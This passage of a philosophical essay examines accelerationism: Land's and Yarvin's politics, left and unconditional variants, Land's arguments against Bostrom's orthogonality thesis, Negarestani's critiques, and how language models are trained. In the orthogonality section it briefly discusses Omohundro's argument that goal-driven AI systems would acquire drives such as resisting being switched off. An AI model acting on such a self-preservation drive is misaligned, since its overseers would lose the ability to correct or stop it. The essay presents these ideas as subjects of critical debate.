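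He also wants to repurpose the infrastructure of finance and logistics instead of smashing it. Fillip's *Decapitalism Left Scarcity and the State* raises four problems with left accelerationism: it neglects labour, leaves unclear whether new technology should come before or after a revolution, handles questions of time and geography badly, and underestimates the repressive power of the state. Warehouse software shows why the order of technology and revolution matters. Software that tracks every parcel could help to supply a city under almost any economic system, but it may also track every worker's toilet breaks, and a new owner would have to rebuild it to remove that tracking. An example of state repression is the military coup that ended Cybersyn along with Allende's government in September 1973.

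Noys remained unconvinced. According to his university's summary of *Malign Velocities*, he objects that accelerationists treat insecure work as a problem with a technological solution. This is unfair to Williams, who writes in e-flux that technological change alone will not be enough. According to a review in 3:AM Magazine, Noys also charges that accelerationists dream of merging with machines and so meeting reality directly, without fantasy. That charge fits Land much better than it fits Williams and Srnicek, who call for a shorter working week.

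Left accelerationists complained that critics kept attacking a view nobody held. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale made this complaint in 2014, when the journalist Malcolm Harris described accelerationism as an attempt to speed the system to its doom. Wolfendale was right that the manifesto didn't take this view, but wrong that nobody had, because Williams had written in 2008 about accelerating the system "to its ultimate demise". Williams was writing about pop music, at least at first, and he had changed his mind by 2013.

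### "The Dark Enlightenment"

Land had moved in the opposite direction. In *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), a long essay he published online in instalments, he argued that democracy obstructs capitalism and should be abolished. In these years he also wrote philosophy about self-improving intelligence, which is separate from this argument.

The essay's economic argument comes largely from the libertarian Hans-Hermann Hoppe. Politicians win elections by promising voters other people's money, and each new benefit creates a group that will vote to keep it. This feedback loop makes society consume more and save less. Politicians also expect to leave office soon. If a port costs 100 to build and brings in 10 a year, a minister with four years left sees a return of 40 and doesn't build it. Someone who owned the country would also count the later years, and would profit after the tenth.

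Land took his remedy from Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who had been blogging since 2007 as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin wanted to turn each state into a company whose shareholders appoint a chief executive with absolute power. Residents would be customers who couldn't vote but could leave, and competition for them would stop the executives from abusing their power. Land also borrowed Yarvin's term "the Cathedral" for the universities and the press. Yarvin believed that they ruled America by deciding what respectable people may think, and that they shared a creed of equality though nobody directed them.

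Land's hostility to equality goes beyond economics. He defends "human biodiversity", a phrase its users apply to supposed inherited differences between races, especially in intelligence. But he thinks genetic engineering will make present racial differences trivial. *Nowhere Fast* quotes his advice to "think face tentacles" when imagining what is coming.

Differences in average test scores between groups don't show that the causes are genetic. Average scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, which is too fast for genes to explain, so the environment has large effects on scores. Even if some differences were inherited, it wouldn't follow that anyone should lose political rights, since few people think that votes should depend on intelligence.

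The Congo Free State is a counterexample to the argument about ownership. King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned it from 1885 to 1908, and his agents took hostages and mutilated people to make them collect rubber. Yarvin could reply that the Congolese had no competing states to move to. But a ruler with no court above him can close the border once people start to leave, as East Germany did in 1961. Many people also can't afford to move or can't find a country that will take them.

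Land's claim that democracy slows economic growth is also uncertain. Daron Acemoglu and three other economists estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20 per cent over 25 years. China's growth shows only that democracy isn't necessary for growth.

Land's proposal also fits badly with his belief that nobody can stop the process. If democracy delays superintelligence by fifty years, voters have considerable influence over it, and most of them will not live to see the delay end. An absolute ruler might have even more influence, since he could ban AI research without asking a parliament, and he would have a reason to if he thought a machine might replace him. Land's argument works only if rival states would punish any ruler who did this. That is Vinge's argument about competition again, and it doesn't require anyone to abolish democracy.

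In 2013 Land seemed to withdraw the recommendation. He told readers to "do nothing", arguing that fatalism "restores something that cannot be stopped". If that is right, it's hard to see why anyone needed a plan for replacing the state.

### Unconditional accelerationism

In 2017 a few bloggers, including Vincent Garton and Edmund Berger, dropped the idea of steering. They called their position unconditional accelerationism because their support for the process didn't depend on whether it served the left or the right. They thought Srnicek and Williams overestimated what planners could do, and that Land's sympathisers made a similar mistake when they designed new kinds of state. In their view, no group can direct the process, so no political programme follows from understanding it.

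They named the resulting attitude "anti-praxis", after the Marxist word for political action guided by theory. *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, by the blogger behind *Nowhere Fast*, complains that readers confuse this with Land's advice to do nothing. He prefers Deleuze's phrase "make yourself worthy of the process". Garton thought people should pursue whatever seemed good or interesting to them, while realising that the main ends they served would not be their own.

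Someone can consistently deny that anyone can steer and still give advice. The ancient Stoics compared a person to a dog tied to a moving cart. The dog can't choose where the cart goes, but it can trot along, which hurts less than being dragged. Likewise, someone who believes in an unstoppable process can recommend calm, curiosity, or learning a trade that machines will be slow to take over.

The word "worthy", however, suggests that the process deserves something from us, which is a form of endorsement. That endorsement doesn't follow from the claim that the process can't be stopped, since an earthquake can't be stopped either and deserves nothing from us. To justify it, unconditional accelerationists would have to say what is good about the process, and their support would then depend on its having that good feature.

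The political conclusion doesn't follow either, because a government that couldn't prevent automation could still tax the owners of the machines and support the people the machines replace. To rule out every political programme, unconditional accelerationists would have to claim that policies like these make no difference, and the history of child labour laws and deposit insurance suggests otherwise. "No one can steer" could also mean either that no individual can steer or that people can't steer even collectively. The first doesn't imply the second, since voters together decide national elections even though no single voter does.

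### What the left version achieved

The New Statesman covered accelerationism in 2016, and the Guardian published a long article about it by Andy Beckett in 2017. The movement was still small. *Malign Velocities*, one of the main books about it, had sold just over 4,000 copies by February 2020.

Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, finds very few accelerationists left. He concedes that a sympathiser could claim success, since technology is now central to political argument, but he thinks the movement replaced the left's fear of technology with an equally uncritical love of it. He notes that the right-wing version has lasted better, citing effective accelerationism, the Silicon Valley movement, as an example.

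Noys blames this partly on Nietzsche's taste for will and myth, which he finds on the left as well as in Land. He admits his own work had the same weakness. The explanation fits Land, but it explains little about Srnicek and Williams, who wanted better economic models. Noys also says accelerationists who turned from Nietzsche to reason and Hegel are still Nietzschean because they emphasise will. By that standard, almost any politics that asks people to change something would count as Nietzschean.

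A simpler explanation is that left accelerationists never found the group Fisher had asked about. The closest thing in Britain was the Labour Party, which promised free broadband and a 32-hour working week at the 2019 election. *Nowhere Fast* treats the broadband plan as an example of a policy that capitalism needed but its defenders called communist. Labour lost heavily, and Boris Johnson's government left broadband to private companies.

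Basic income did better. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to pay for a study that gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people in a comparison group. Srnicek and Williams had wanted a payment large enough for people to refuse bad jobs, but $1,000 a month doesn't cover rent and food in most American cities.

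## Land's later case for self-improving intelligence, and the replies, 2011–2025

Land thought nobody could steer the process, while left accelerationists spent these years looking for someone who could. He kept asking where it was heading. From 2011 he wrote mostly on blogs, first *Urban Future* and then *Outside in*, whose posts a publisher later collected as *Xenosystems*. The posts are uneven and often stray into politics, but he argues more clearly in them than in his Warwick texts. Three of his arguments, about the purpose of capitalism, the goals of a superintelligence, and what people really want, don't depend on time travel or the abolition of democracy.

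### Teleoplexy

"Teleoplexy" is Land's word for a process whose means become its ends, so that it appears to pursue a purpose of its own. It is the title of an essay he published in 2014, but he had already described the reversal in a 2013 blog post, "Monkey Business", which Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* quotes. He wrote there that people acquire resources as tools for some higher purpose, until acquiring them becomes "a commanding telos", or governing end. Together with his 2017 essay, this gives the following argument:

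1. In a modern economy, growth pays for more growth, until growth is what the economy is for.
2. Prices show which changes bring more growth, and investment follows prices.
3. The faster the economy changes, the less time people have to decide about it.
4. So the economy improves itself for its own sake, and people can't redirect it.

Part of this comes from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who in the 1880s described "roundabout production", in which people who can wait produce more by making tools first. Suppose a woman can catch 4 fish a day by hand. If she lives on dried fish for 5 days while she makes a net, she can then catch 12 a day, and if she spends another 10 days building a boat, she can catch 40. Over 30 days, including building time, she would catch 120 fish by hand, 300 with the net alone, or 600 with the net and the boat.

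The example also shows how pursuing a means could keep someone from reaching the end. If there is always another tool that could bring a bigger catch later, and she always chooses the bigger catch, she will never go fishing.

Whole economies don't behave like this. Investment has taken roughly a quarter of world output since the 1970s, and households still consume more than half. If means were replacing ends, investment's share should have risen a lot. China, where Land was living, has invested more than 40 per cent for about twenty years, but its government now wants households to spend more. Land could reply that households are only another component. Palladium describes people in this system as labour, nominal owners and a source of demand. But if every meal counts as an investment in the person who eats it, no pattern of spending could be evidence against the claim.

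Land writes in the 2017 essay, "It grows in order to grow." The phrase "in order to" would be justified, as it is for ants' trails, if the economy had its present features because they made it grow. That explanation is plausible for some features, such as the limited-liability company, which spread because it was good at raising capital, but less plausible for others, such as the weekend.

*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article in a Vilnius University journal, finds that Land traces real tendencies in capitalism but contradicts himself. It raises the climate crisis as an objection to his vision of a technological singularity. The objection is reasonable, because a process can support growth for centuries and still destroy the conditions that growth depends on.

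Land also protects the argument with a definition. He says that anything that consistently feeds acceleration must "necessarily, or by essence, be capital", and he dismisses left accelerationism on this ground. So if a state laboratory with no shareholders built a superintelligence, he could call the laboratory capital, and his claim about capital would be true only because of how he uses the word.

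### The time left to decide

In his "brake failure" argument, Land says that people wrongly assume the time they have to think is fixed. He compares the collapse of that time to the crushing of the fuel in a hydrogen bomb, where one explosion sets off a larger one.

Suppose a parliament needs four years to study a technology and pass a law about it. If the technology changes every eight years, the law applies for four years before the technology is replaced. If it changes every four years, the law takes effect just as the technology becomes obsolete. If it changes every two, the law is two generations behind. Something like this does happen to laws that describe particular devices.

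But a parliament can write a law without naming specific devices. A speed limit applies to cars that nobody has designed yet. Governments can also decide in advance, as when the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had stationed one there. In March 2020 governments closed much of the world economy within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Land's statement three years earlier that doing anything "would take too long". His premise is true of slow institutions that wait for each change before responding, but his argument works only if it is true of every institution.

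In "Teleoplexy" Land also writes that "Acceleration is techonomic time", combining "technology" and "economics" in one word. Non's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* connects this with a game in which the players' moves change the rules. The comparison suits financial markets, where a new kind of contract can alter what everyone else has to do. It also gives some hope to people who want to steer acceleration, because their moves can change the rules too.

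### Bostrom's thesis

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2012 that we can't tell what a superintelligence would want from its intelligence alone. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name compares intelligence and final goals to the orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph. The standard example is an AI that far exceeds any human mind and cares only about making paperclips.

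A simple argument for the thesis imagines a superintelligence that loves poetry but is paid to make as many paperclips as possible. It could surely work out how, so working out how doesn't depend on loving paperclips. Another machine, whose final goal was to make paperclips, could therefore use the same plans.

Bostrom didn't claim that every combination is equally likely, or that all of them would last. He allowed that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. In *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with almost arbitrary goals can exist. He compares the thesis with David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but talks about goals instead of ethics to avoid assuming that a machine's motives resemble ours.

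### Land against orthogonality

Land's opponents included Michael Anissimov, a neoreactionary who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Land complained that orthogonalists treat intelligence as a tool for values that come from somewhere else. He began his reply with a point they accept. Omohundro (2008) had argued that AI systems of many different designs would develop some of the same drives from pursuing goals, without anyone programming the drives in. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't make any otherwise, and so does a machine whose goal is to cure malaria. Both also have reasons to use resources efficiently, acquire more of them and become more inventive.

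Land's argument then goes like this:

1. Almost any goal gives an intelligence the drives that Omohundro described.
2. Nature has never produced a final value except by letting an instrumental one overgrow.
3. An intelligence that improves itself will out-compete one that doesn't.
4. So the intelligences that last will want more intelligence, and Omohundro's drives are the only real purposes.

The second premise comes from "Against Orthogonality", which the blogger Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a 2017 reply to Land. Pollack finds the premise plausible. Love and loyalty may have started as ways of spreading genes, and people came to value them for themselves. But this premise works against Land's conclusion. People love adopted children, who don't carry their genes. If parental love began as an instrument and became a final value, at least one final value isn't on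 Omohundro's list.

Land further claims that looking outside nature for purposes has no prospect of success, which Pollack calls a statement of faith. In his view, either there is a God who gives people a purpose, or there isn't and they may choose any goal they like. He would then choose the health and happiness of human societies, and Land's account of how values arose gives him no reason to choose intelligence instead.

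The premise about competition is stronger. Suppose two machines each control 100 units of resources. One reinvests all its gains and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its gains on paperclips and grows by 9 per cent. After 500 years the first has about 96 times as much as the second. If they are fighting over the same resources, the paperclip machine would probably lose long before then.

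A clever paperclip machine would foresee this and postpone making paperclips. It would then grow at 10 per cent too, so competition wouldn't favor a machine that wanted only intelligence over it. *book review xenosystems*, an essay on the LessWrong forum by an admirer of Land, similarly argues that a paperclip maximizer and an AI with human values would agree about what to do for millions of years. Both would begin by gathering energy and building computers, and they would disagree only about what these were ultimately for.

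Land could answer that a goal an agent postpones forever isn't much of a goal. If the competition never ends, the paperclip machine keeps improving itself and never makes paperclips, like the woman who builds better boats and never goes fishing. This is a good answer, but it depends on the competition never ending. If one machine defeats the others, or they divide the reachable resources and stop fighting, a surviving paperclip machine will start making paperclips. Permanent rivalry also becomes less likely the more decisive the advantage of intelligence is.

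### What can exist and what survives

Most of this is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, because his thesis is about which minds can exist and the argument from competition is about which ones last. A company can promise its shareholders never to grow, and some do, but we would expect few of them among the world's largest. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a later restatement of Land's case, uses this distinction. It claims only that goals pursued through intelligence have a systematic advantage among agents that improve themselves and compete in rich environments. It adds that this doesn't guarantee compatibility with humans.

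That is a better claim than Land's because evidence can bear on it. The evidence from biology isn't encouraging. After more than three billion years of competition, plants and bacteria still make up most of the living matter on earth. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which is a lot when food is scarce. A sea squirt larva has a simple brain while it swims, but it absorbs most of that brain after attaching itself to a rock.

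Land asked whether deliberately holding back one's own thinking could ever do better than escalating it unconditionally. The sea squirt shows that less thinking can be an advantage, though it doesn't choose to think less. Palladium argues instead that agents who devote themselves to the progress of intelligence in general may lose to smaller ones who look after themselves. A company that gave all its discoveries to its rivals would do a great deal for global intelligence but might go bankrupt. So even if competition favours intelligence, it may favour the selfish kind, which seeks more intelligence only when it benefits from doing so.

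Land contradicts Bostrom in a post called "Stupid Monsters". He argues that an advanced intelligence has to act on itself, so it would examine its goals as well as the means to them, and would be too intelligent to go on caring about paperclips. His evidence is that evolution shaped humans to spread their genes, but they didn't stick to that goal, as their use of contraception shows.

The example shows that an intelligent creature can abandon the purpose that produced it, but not that it will adopt intelligence as its purpose instead. People who limit the size of their families mostly spend the time saved on work, friends and television. Yudkowsky uses the same fact as evidence that it is hard to give an AI the intended goals, and the fact supports that conclusion better. A paperclip machine could also examine its goal and find nothing wrong with it, because a machine that cares only about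 paperclips has no standard by which they would be stupid.

The LessWrong reviewer thinks both sides are wrong, because intelligence eliminates some goals. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay 10p for each swap he prefers. After three swaps he has his original drink back and is 30p poorer. A more intelligent man would notice and sort out his preferences. So goals aren't completely independent of intelligence, but many different goals are still consistent. Someone who always prefers juice wouldn't lose money this way, and neither would an agent that always prefers paperclips.

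### Gandhi's pill and the Pythia argument

The same reviewer considers "Will-to-Think" Land's best essay on the subject. It revises a thought experiment by writers on AI safety, in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he opposes killing now and can foresee that he would kill if he took it. This is supposed to show why an intelligent agent would protect its goals. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may alter his values in ways he can't foresee, since he would have to take it to think them through. Land says the choice is yes or no, and depends on whether we trust anything more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing.

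*book review xenosystems* quotes the end of the essay: "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia. Thus, what we really want, is Pythia." The Pythia was the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi, and Land uses the name for a superior intelligence. Laid out in steps, with the missing one supplied, the argument is:

1. Everything that we consistently want leads through greater intelligence.
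2. If everything we want leads through something, that thing is what we really want. (Land doesn't state this.)
3. So what we really want is greater intelligence.

In a reply published by Triple Ampersand, Negarestani argues that a necessary means isn't a goal. He needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen rather than writing. He says the meaning of "want" changes during the argument, from a goal to a stage on the way to the goal, and finally to a person's true desire.

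The oxygen example is a stronger objection to Land than Negarestani says. People need oxygen to get anything they want, but they also need water and enough warmth to survive. By Land's reasoning, each of these would be what we really want, and they can't all be.

Negarestani thinks Land mentioned roundabout production to make the step look like economics. In Böhm-Bawerk's account, a detour is worth taking because of what it leads to, as when someone makes a net to catch fish. Land treats the unavoidable part of the route as the destination. Negarestani says that if everyone really had to go through a superintelligence to get what they wanted, the sane response would be to demand the right to contest it, go round it or get rid of it.

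The first premise is also doubtful. Some things people want, such as finishing a marathon, depend more on effort than on intelligence. Others require intelligence only up to a point. A couple who want a quiet life by the sea need only enough intelligence to manage a household, and a superintelligence nearby might well spoil that life.

The remaining questions are whether Gandhi should take the pill and whether it is contradictory to trust anything above intelligence. A commenter on LessWrong argued that Gandhi has other options besides taking or refusing the pill. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what preserving his values would mean. The reviewer would take the pill, and replied that thinking about such questions changes people's values anyway. Sometimes it does, but someone reading moral philosophy can stop at each step and ask whether he agrees,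 which the pill doesn't allow.

Land also argues that anyone who reasons against the will to think is already relying on thought, so only those who favor it can think the matter through without undermining themselves. But people often decide, by thinking, to limit their later thinking. A man on his way to a party hands over his car keys because he knows he will reason badly when drunk. He isn't contradicting himself, and neither would Gandhi be if he thought carefully and decided not to take the pill. Trusting intelligence as a guide is also different from wanting more of it in the world. A patient trusts her surgeon's judgment because the surgeon is working for her, and she wouldn't want a cleverer surgeon who cared more about experiments than about treating her.

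### Surviving and being right

Negarestani's essay began as a talk, and he warns that it won't be polite. Some of it is about Land's personality, or the kind of reader who admires fictional predators, which has no bearing on whether the arguments work. But he also makes a serious objection to everything Land says about competition, that surviving selection isn't the same as being justified. If one intelligence out-competes another, we still need a standard from outside the contest to say that it deserved to win or that its goals were better.

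He also distinguishes the traits that survive selection from the traits it selects for. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, and the thumping noise they make came along with the pumping. Similarly, successful firms' heavy use of computing doesn't show that markets select for intelligence. Markets might select for patents or friends in government, and the computing might come along with those.

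Negarestani takes the distinction from Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Most biologists rejected their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*, partly because they can often make the distinction by experiment. Negarestani's objection doesn't depend on the rest of the book, but Land could respond much as the biologists did, by comparing similar firms that differ mainly in how much computing they use and seeing which grow. The objection doesn't refute Land, but it shows that he needs evidence he hasn't supplied.

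Selection also depends on an environment that people can change. Negarestani draws on Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who developed a general science of organisation. Bogdanov thought that selection happens everywhere but works differently depending on how people organise things. For example, when the United States tightened its limits on car exhaust in the 1970s, manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters to most new cars. The market still selected among cars, but not the same ones as before. Negarestani thinks Land mistakes one local kind of selection, the crudest kind of market, for reality itself.

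### What a price can tell you

In Land's argument from teleoplexy, prices guide the process. Negarestani replies that a price is a signal rather than a reason. It records what happened under particular conditions of power, scarcity and force. In Bengal in 1943, the price of rice rose several times over while rural wages lagged far behind, and two or three million people died. The price correctly signalled that rice was scarce and that some buyers could pay, but it did not justify letting farm labourers starve.

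His slogan is a little too strong, because a price can be a reason to believe something. If solar panels cost a tenth of what they once did, that is an excellent reason to think manufacturers have learned to make them cheaply. The low price is a reason to do something only if we have an aim, such as cheap electricity. The market can't supply that aim, because the price would be the same whether the panels powered a hospital or a casino.

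One of Negarestani's examples is Land's book *Templexity* (2014), about the time-travel film *Looper*. In the film, a man from the future tells a young assassin to go to China, and Land reads this as a sign that the future is Chinese. Negarestani attributes the choice of China to co-production terms and the prospect of distribution there. The filmmakers had planned to use Paris until a Chinese company offered to help pay for scenes in Shanghai. Their decision is evidence of how films were financed in 2011, not of where the future lies, though Land could reply that the market chose Shanghai and that this proves his point.

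Land describes the improvement that markets bring as absolute but obscure. Negarestani answers that if the improvement is obscure, we can only obey it, not defend it as improvement. If a doctor says a patient is getting better in a way that neither the patient nor any test could ever detect, we have no reason to call it getting better. This objection seems right, and it matters for the whole theory. Land says that teleoplexy is "indistinguishable from intelligence", but without a standard of improvement we can't distinguish it from mere change either.

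### Whether time can test an ideal

Lê had already defended Land against Negarestani in "Spirit in the Crypt" (2019). According to Negarestani, who is a party to the dispute, Lê proposes to replace the exchange of reasons with an automatic test in which "only time will tell". Lê calls Negarestani's rationalism a dogmatic humanism because it requires any intelligence to follow a community's shared rules of meaning, a requirement that comes from Negarestani's own theory of mind. Lê thinks superior intelligences will filter out our idealised beliefs better than our discussions can.

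This is close to Land's view of science. *book review xenosystems* quotes his remark that the failure of a theory "cannot -- ultimately -- be a matter of agreement". An experiment, like a business, can fail regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Land also calls science an exclusively capitalist phenomenon. The reviewer doubts this because fascist and communist countries had science too. Negarestani says the claim erases every other tradition of inquiry.

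Lê has a point about the limits of discussion. In October 1903 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article doubting that people would soon build a useful flying machine, and the Wright brothers' flight that December settled the question better than further debate could have.

Negarestani answers that "only time will tell" defeats itself, because anyone who says it is giving a reason while pretending that reasons are obsolete. This isn't decisive, because people can have good reasons to stop arguing. Two friends who can't agree on who should go first, for example, may sensibly toss a coin. Negarestani's more important reply is that a process can't set the standard by which we judge its results. The coin toss settles who goes first without showing that she deserved to. Newcomb's question had a standard that everyone understood, since the machine would either fly or not, but there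 is no such test for an ideal. Crusaders and inquisitors had destroyed the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, by the early fourteenth century. We can conclude that the Cathars were weaker than their enemies, but not whether they were right to reject wealth.

He also uses a puzzle from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to argue that time is not an impartial judge. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each will wait forever for the fork on the right. One solution is to number the forks and require everyone to pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first, but somebody has to make that rule.

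Lê might say he was never talking about deserving anything. Lê's *Capitalism as Singularity* introduces a 2023 interview in which he argued that the singularity has already happened. If so, the test has been running for some time. A reader replied that much of what people credit to intelligence may come from blind trial and error. In that case, time could filter out our ideals without any superior intelligence, and we would have even less reason to trust the result.

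Negarestani's alternative is to build institutions in which people can challenge, correct and repair a powerful system. He would also grant a machine that could bind itself by reasons a claim not to be a slave, and deny authority to any machine that couldn't, however capable it was. He goes too far when he says that intelligence nobody can make intelligible isn't intelligence. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake, and it went on to win the game. Players have since studied the move and learned from it, so it passes Negarestani's test. But they understood the move only after seeing its effect, and with a more dangerous machine that might be too late to correct anything.

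## Does language lead to superintelligence? 2018–2026

Negarestani's criticism of Land depends on a theory of language. He thinks a mind must be able to give reasons and answer objections, which it can't do without a language. Some readers of accelerationism make a bigger claim, that language has been turning into a superintelligence all along. In their account, speech led to writing, writing to print, print to computer code, and code to large language models, and the next stage is superintelligence.

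### Who asserts the chain

It is hard to find a prominent writer who asserts the whole claim that language leads to superintelligence. Burroughs reversed the usual order of speech and writing by putting writing first, and his word virus never becomes intelligent. Land argues from capital, not language. He describes markets building machine intelligence because it is profitable, and Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, observe that capitalism and AI are nearly interchangeable in his work.

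Land was more interested in escaping language than in where it leads. According to the blurb of his collected writings, as reproduced by synthetic zerø, they end with attempts at a "numerical anti-language". In an essay for Triple Ampersand, Negarestani cites a memoir of the Warwick years in which Land proposes small groups that would "undo language". That proposal fits poorly with the idea that language is carrying history towards superintelligence.

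The American writer Erik Davis comes closer to the chain in Burning Shore's *AI EEEEEEE!!!* (2023). He calls the AI then arriving on people's screens a "language alien", and says that machines which handle language so well make it easier to glimpse Burroughs's virus. He draws partly on Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two critics of the technology industry, who pointed out that developers had stopped building a separate system for each task and started treating everything as a language.

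But Davis doesn't think superintelligence has to follow. He objects to the fatalism of Sam Altman, who wrote that humanity might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger program. Davis can't imagine why anyone with real power over AI wouldn't halt its development.

Each stage in the chain helped make the next one possible but didn't cause it. Korean printers were using movable metal type by 1377, decades before Gutenberg, but it didn't transform Korea as quickly as it did Europe. Language models needed graphics chips, which companies had developed mainly for video games. So a history that mentions only language leaves out much of what happened.

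The first four links in the chain also don't show whether the fifth is possible. They have already happened, which makes the fifth feel like the obvious next step.

### Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit*

Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) makes the most careful argument connecting language with general intelligence. Triple Ampersand (2020) contrasts his sources with Land's. Land builds on Bataille and looks for ways to dissolve the self, whereas Negarestani builds on G. W. F. Hegel, for whom "spirit" meant roughly the life of a community that can think about what it is doing.

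In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. A general intelligence can revise its own beliefs and aims, as well as react to its surroundings.
2. To revise a belief, it has to treat the belief as something that could be incorrect.
3. Nobody can set a standard of correctness entirely alone, because then whatever seemed right would be right.
4. People hold one another to shared standards by giving reasons and asking for them, and they do this in a language.
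5. So a general intelligence needs a shared language, and mind is something that communities have achieved over history.

Negarestani draws here on the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. One of Brandom's examples is a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. A child who says "red" may be responding to the same colour, but unlike the parrot, she knows that a red ball is coloured and isn't green all over, and she can take back what she said if someone shows her that the light in the room is red.

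The claim that standards must be social is the most doubtful step. A castaway who counts the days by cutting notches in a tree can notice, without being told, that he has missed one when the full moon comes earlier than his count predicts. Negarestani could reply that the castaway learned to count from other people. That is true, but it doesn't show that every possible mind must learn this way. An engineering program can test a bridge design in a simulation and change it if the bridge collapses.

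Even if the argument works, it shows only that general intelligence requires language, not that language guarantees it. People have had language for at least fifty thousand years, and for most of that time they had no writing and built nothing that could think. Negarestani's argument is also about general intelligence, which people already have, so it doesn't show whether anything far more intelligent than people is possible.

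His account gives language a role that the chain leaves out. If people use language to ask for reasons, they can also use it to ask why anyone should build a superintelligence. The philosopher Thomas Moynihan, reviewing the book with this contrast in mind, compares certain admirers of superintelligence to Mr Mystic, who makes Kant's philosophy as dark as possible in an 1817 novel by Thomas Love Peacock. In Moynihan's view, these admirers now expect machines that will reach back from the future and cancel everything merely human.

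*A Darkness unto Itself*, a later essay published by Triple Ampersand that appears to be Negarestani's, keeps the book's account as a test of rational agency. But it says the book's picture of how a mind develops "should no longer be construed as the likely trajectory of contemporary AI". It also says present systems can become better at acting without developing the kind of rational unity the book describes.

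This concession is sensible, but it gives readers less reason to find the book reassuring. A system might design drugs, run a company and write better software than any engineer without being able to bind itself to a promise. Negarestani would deny that it was a general intelligence in his sense, but it could still be a superintelligence. So the superintelligence people worry about may not require a shared practice of giving reasons.

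### Predicting the next word

Large language models first learned language by predicting text, whereas Negarestani's child learns to speak by having other people correct what she says. In Shanahan and Singler's example, the system is given the words "Once upon a time" and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. Suppose "there" gets 0.8, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.2. The system then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so it picks "there" four times in five. If it does, it adds "there" to the text and repeats the process with "Once upon a time there".

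If it now gives "was" a probability of 0.75 and then gives "a" a probability of 0.5, the chance that it writes "there was a" is

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3.

A few steps later there may be a fierce dragon.

The probabilities come from training. At first the program's settings are random, so "there" is no more likely than "carburettor". Each time the training text continues with "there", an algorithm changes the settings slightly to make "there" more likely after the same words. It does this for trillions of tokens.

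This simple task can produce something clever because a lot of text is hard to predict without knowing something about its subject. To give a high probability to the right number after "17 × 6 =", a program must have either memorised the answer or found a way to work it out. It can't memorise every calculation, so at some point finding a method is the better way to reduce its errors.

### What later training adds

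Developers then train the model to behave like an assistant, using sample conversations and people's judgments of its answers. They also train it on tasks whose results a computer can check. Suppose a model tries the same algebra problem 16 times and a program finds that 4 of the answers are right. Training makes the steps in those 4 attempts more probable, even if nobody has written those steps down before.

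In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taken a model trained to predict text and trained it further on problems with checkable answers, without first having it imitate worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its basic training on text hadn't changed, so that training alone can't explain the improvement.

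Tools take the model further from pure prediction. A model can write a short program, which other software runs before adding the result to the text. Whether the program works depends on the computer rather than on how people usually talk about programs. Developers can reward the model when the program works, and can also reward it for completing tasks that take hundreds of steps.

The recent gains came from prediction combined with checkable tasks, tools and enormous numbers of chips, so they don't support an explanation based on language alone. Much of the text had been online for years before anyone spent enough money to train on so much of it. Land's emphasis on capital explains the gains better than the linguistic chain does.

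Language still seems to have been a very good place to start. DeepSeek's method works only if some of the attempts succeed, and a program with random settings would practically never produce a correct proof. In 2017 the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without training on any text, by playing millions of games against itself. But it was given the rules, and a game of chess ends with a clear result. Nobody knows how to turn all of law or medicine into a game like that, but text gives a model a rough knowledge of both.

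A defender of the chain could say that code and mathematics are languages too, and so are pictures once they are converted into tokens. "Language" would then mean any sequence that a machine can learn to predict. This makes the claim much harder to refute but leaves it with little content, because almost anything a computer handles would count as language. Land protects his claim about capital in much the same way.

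### Language models as a word virus

Davis's comparison with Burroughs's virus has some merit. Burroughs thought the word needed a human host, but text can now reproduce without anyone reading it. A model can write a sentence, a website can publish it automatically, and a company can collect it to train another model.

Shanahan and Singler describe a joke that spread partly in this way. In 2024, pairs of copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus produced long, mystical conversations, and some of that material was used to train a new chatbot, Terminal of Truths. The chatbot posted on the social network X about a fictional being based on a pornographic internet meme, and announced that it would keep writing until it had brought the being into existence. An anonymous user then created a cryptocurrency named after the being. In little more than a week, the coin's market value exceeded 500 million dollars.

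This is a good example of hyperstition, but the story succeeded mainly through people's actions, roughly as advertising does. Andy Ayrey created the chatbot, someone else made the coin, and investors bought it, presumably because they expected other investors to buy it too.

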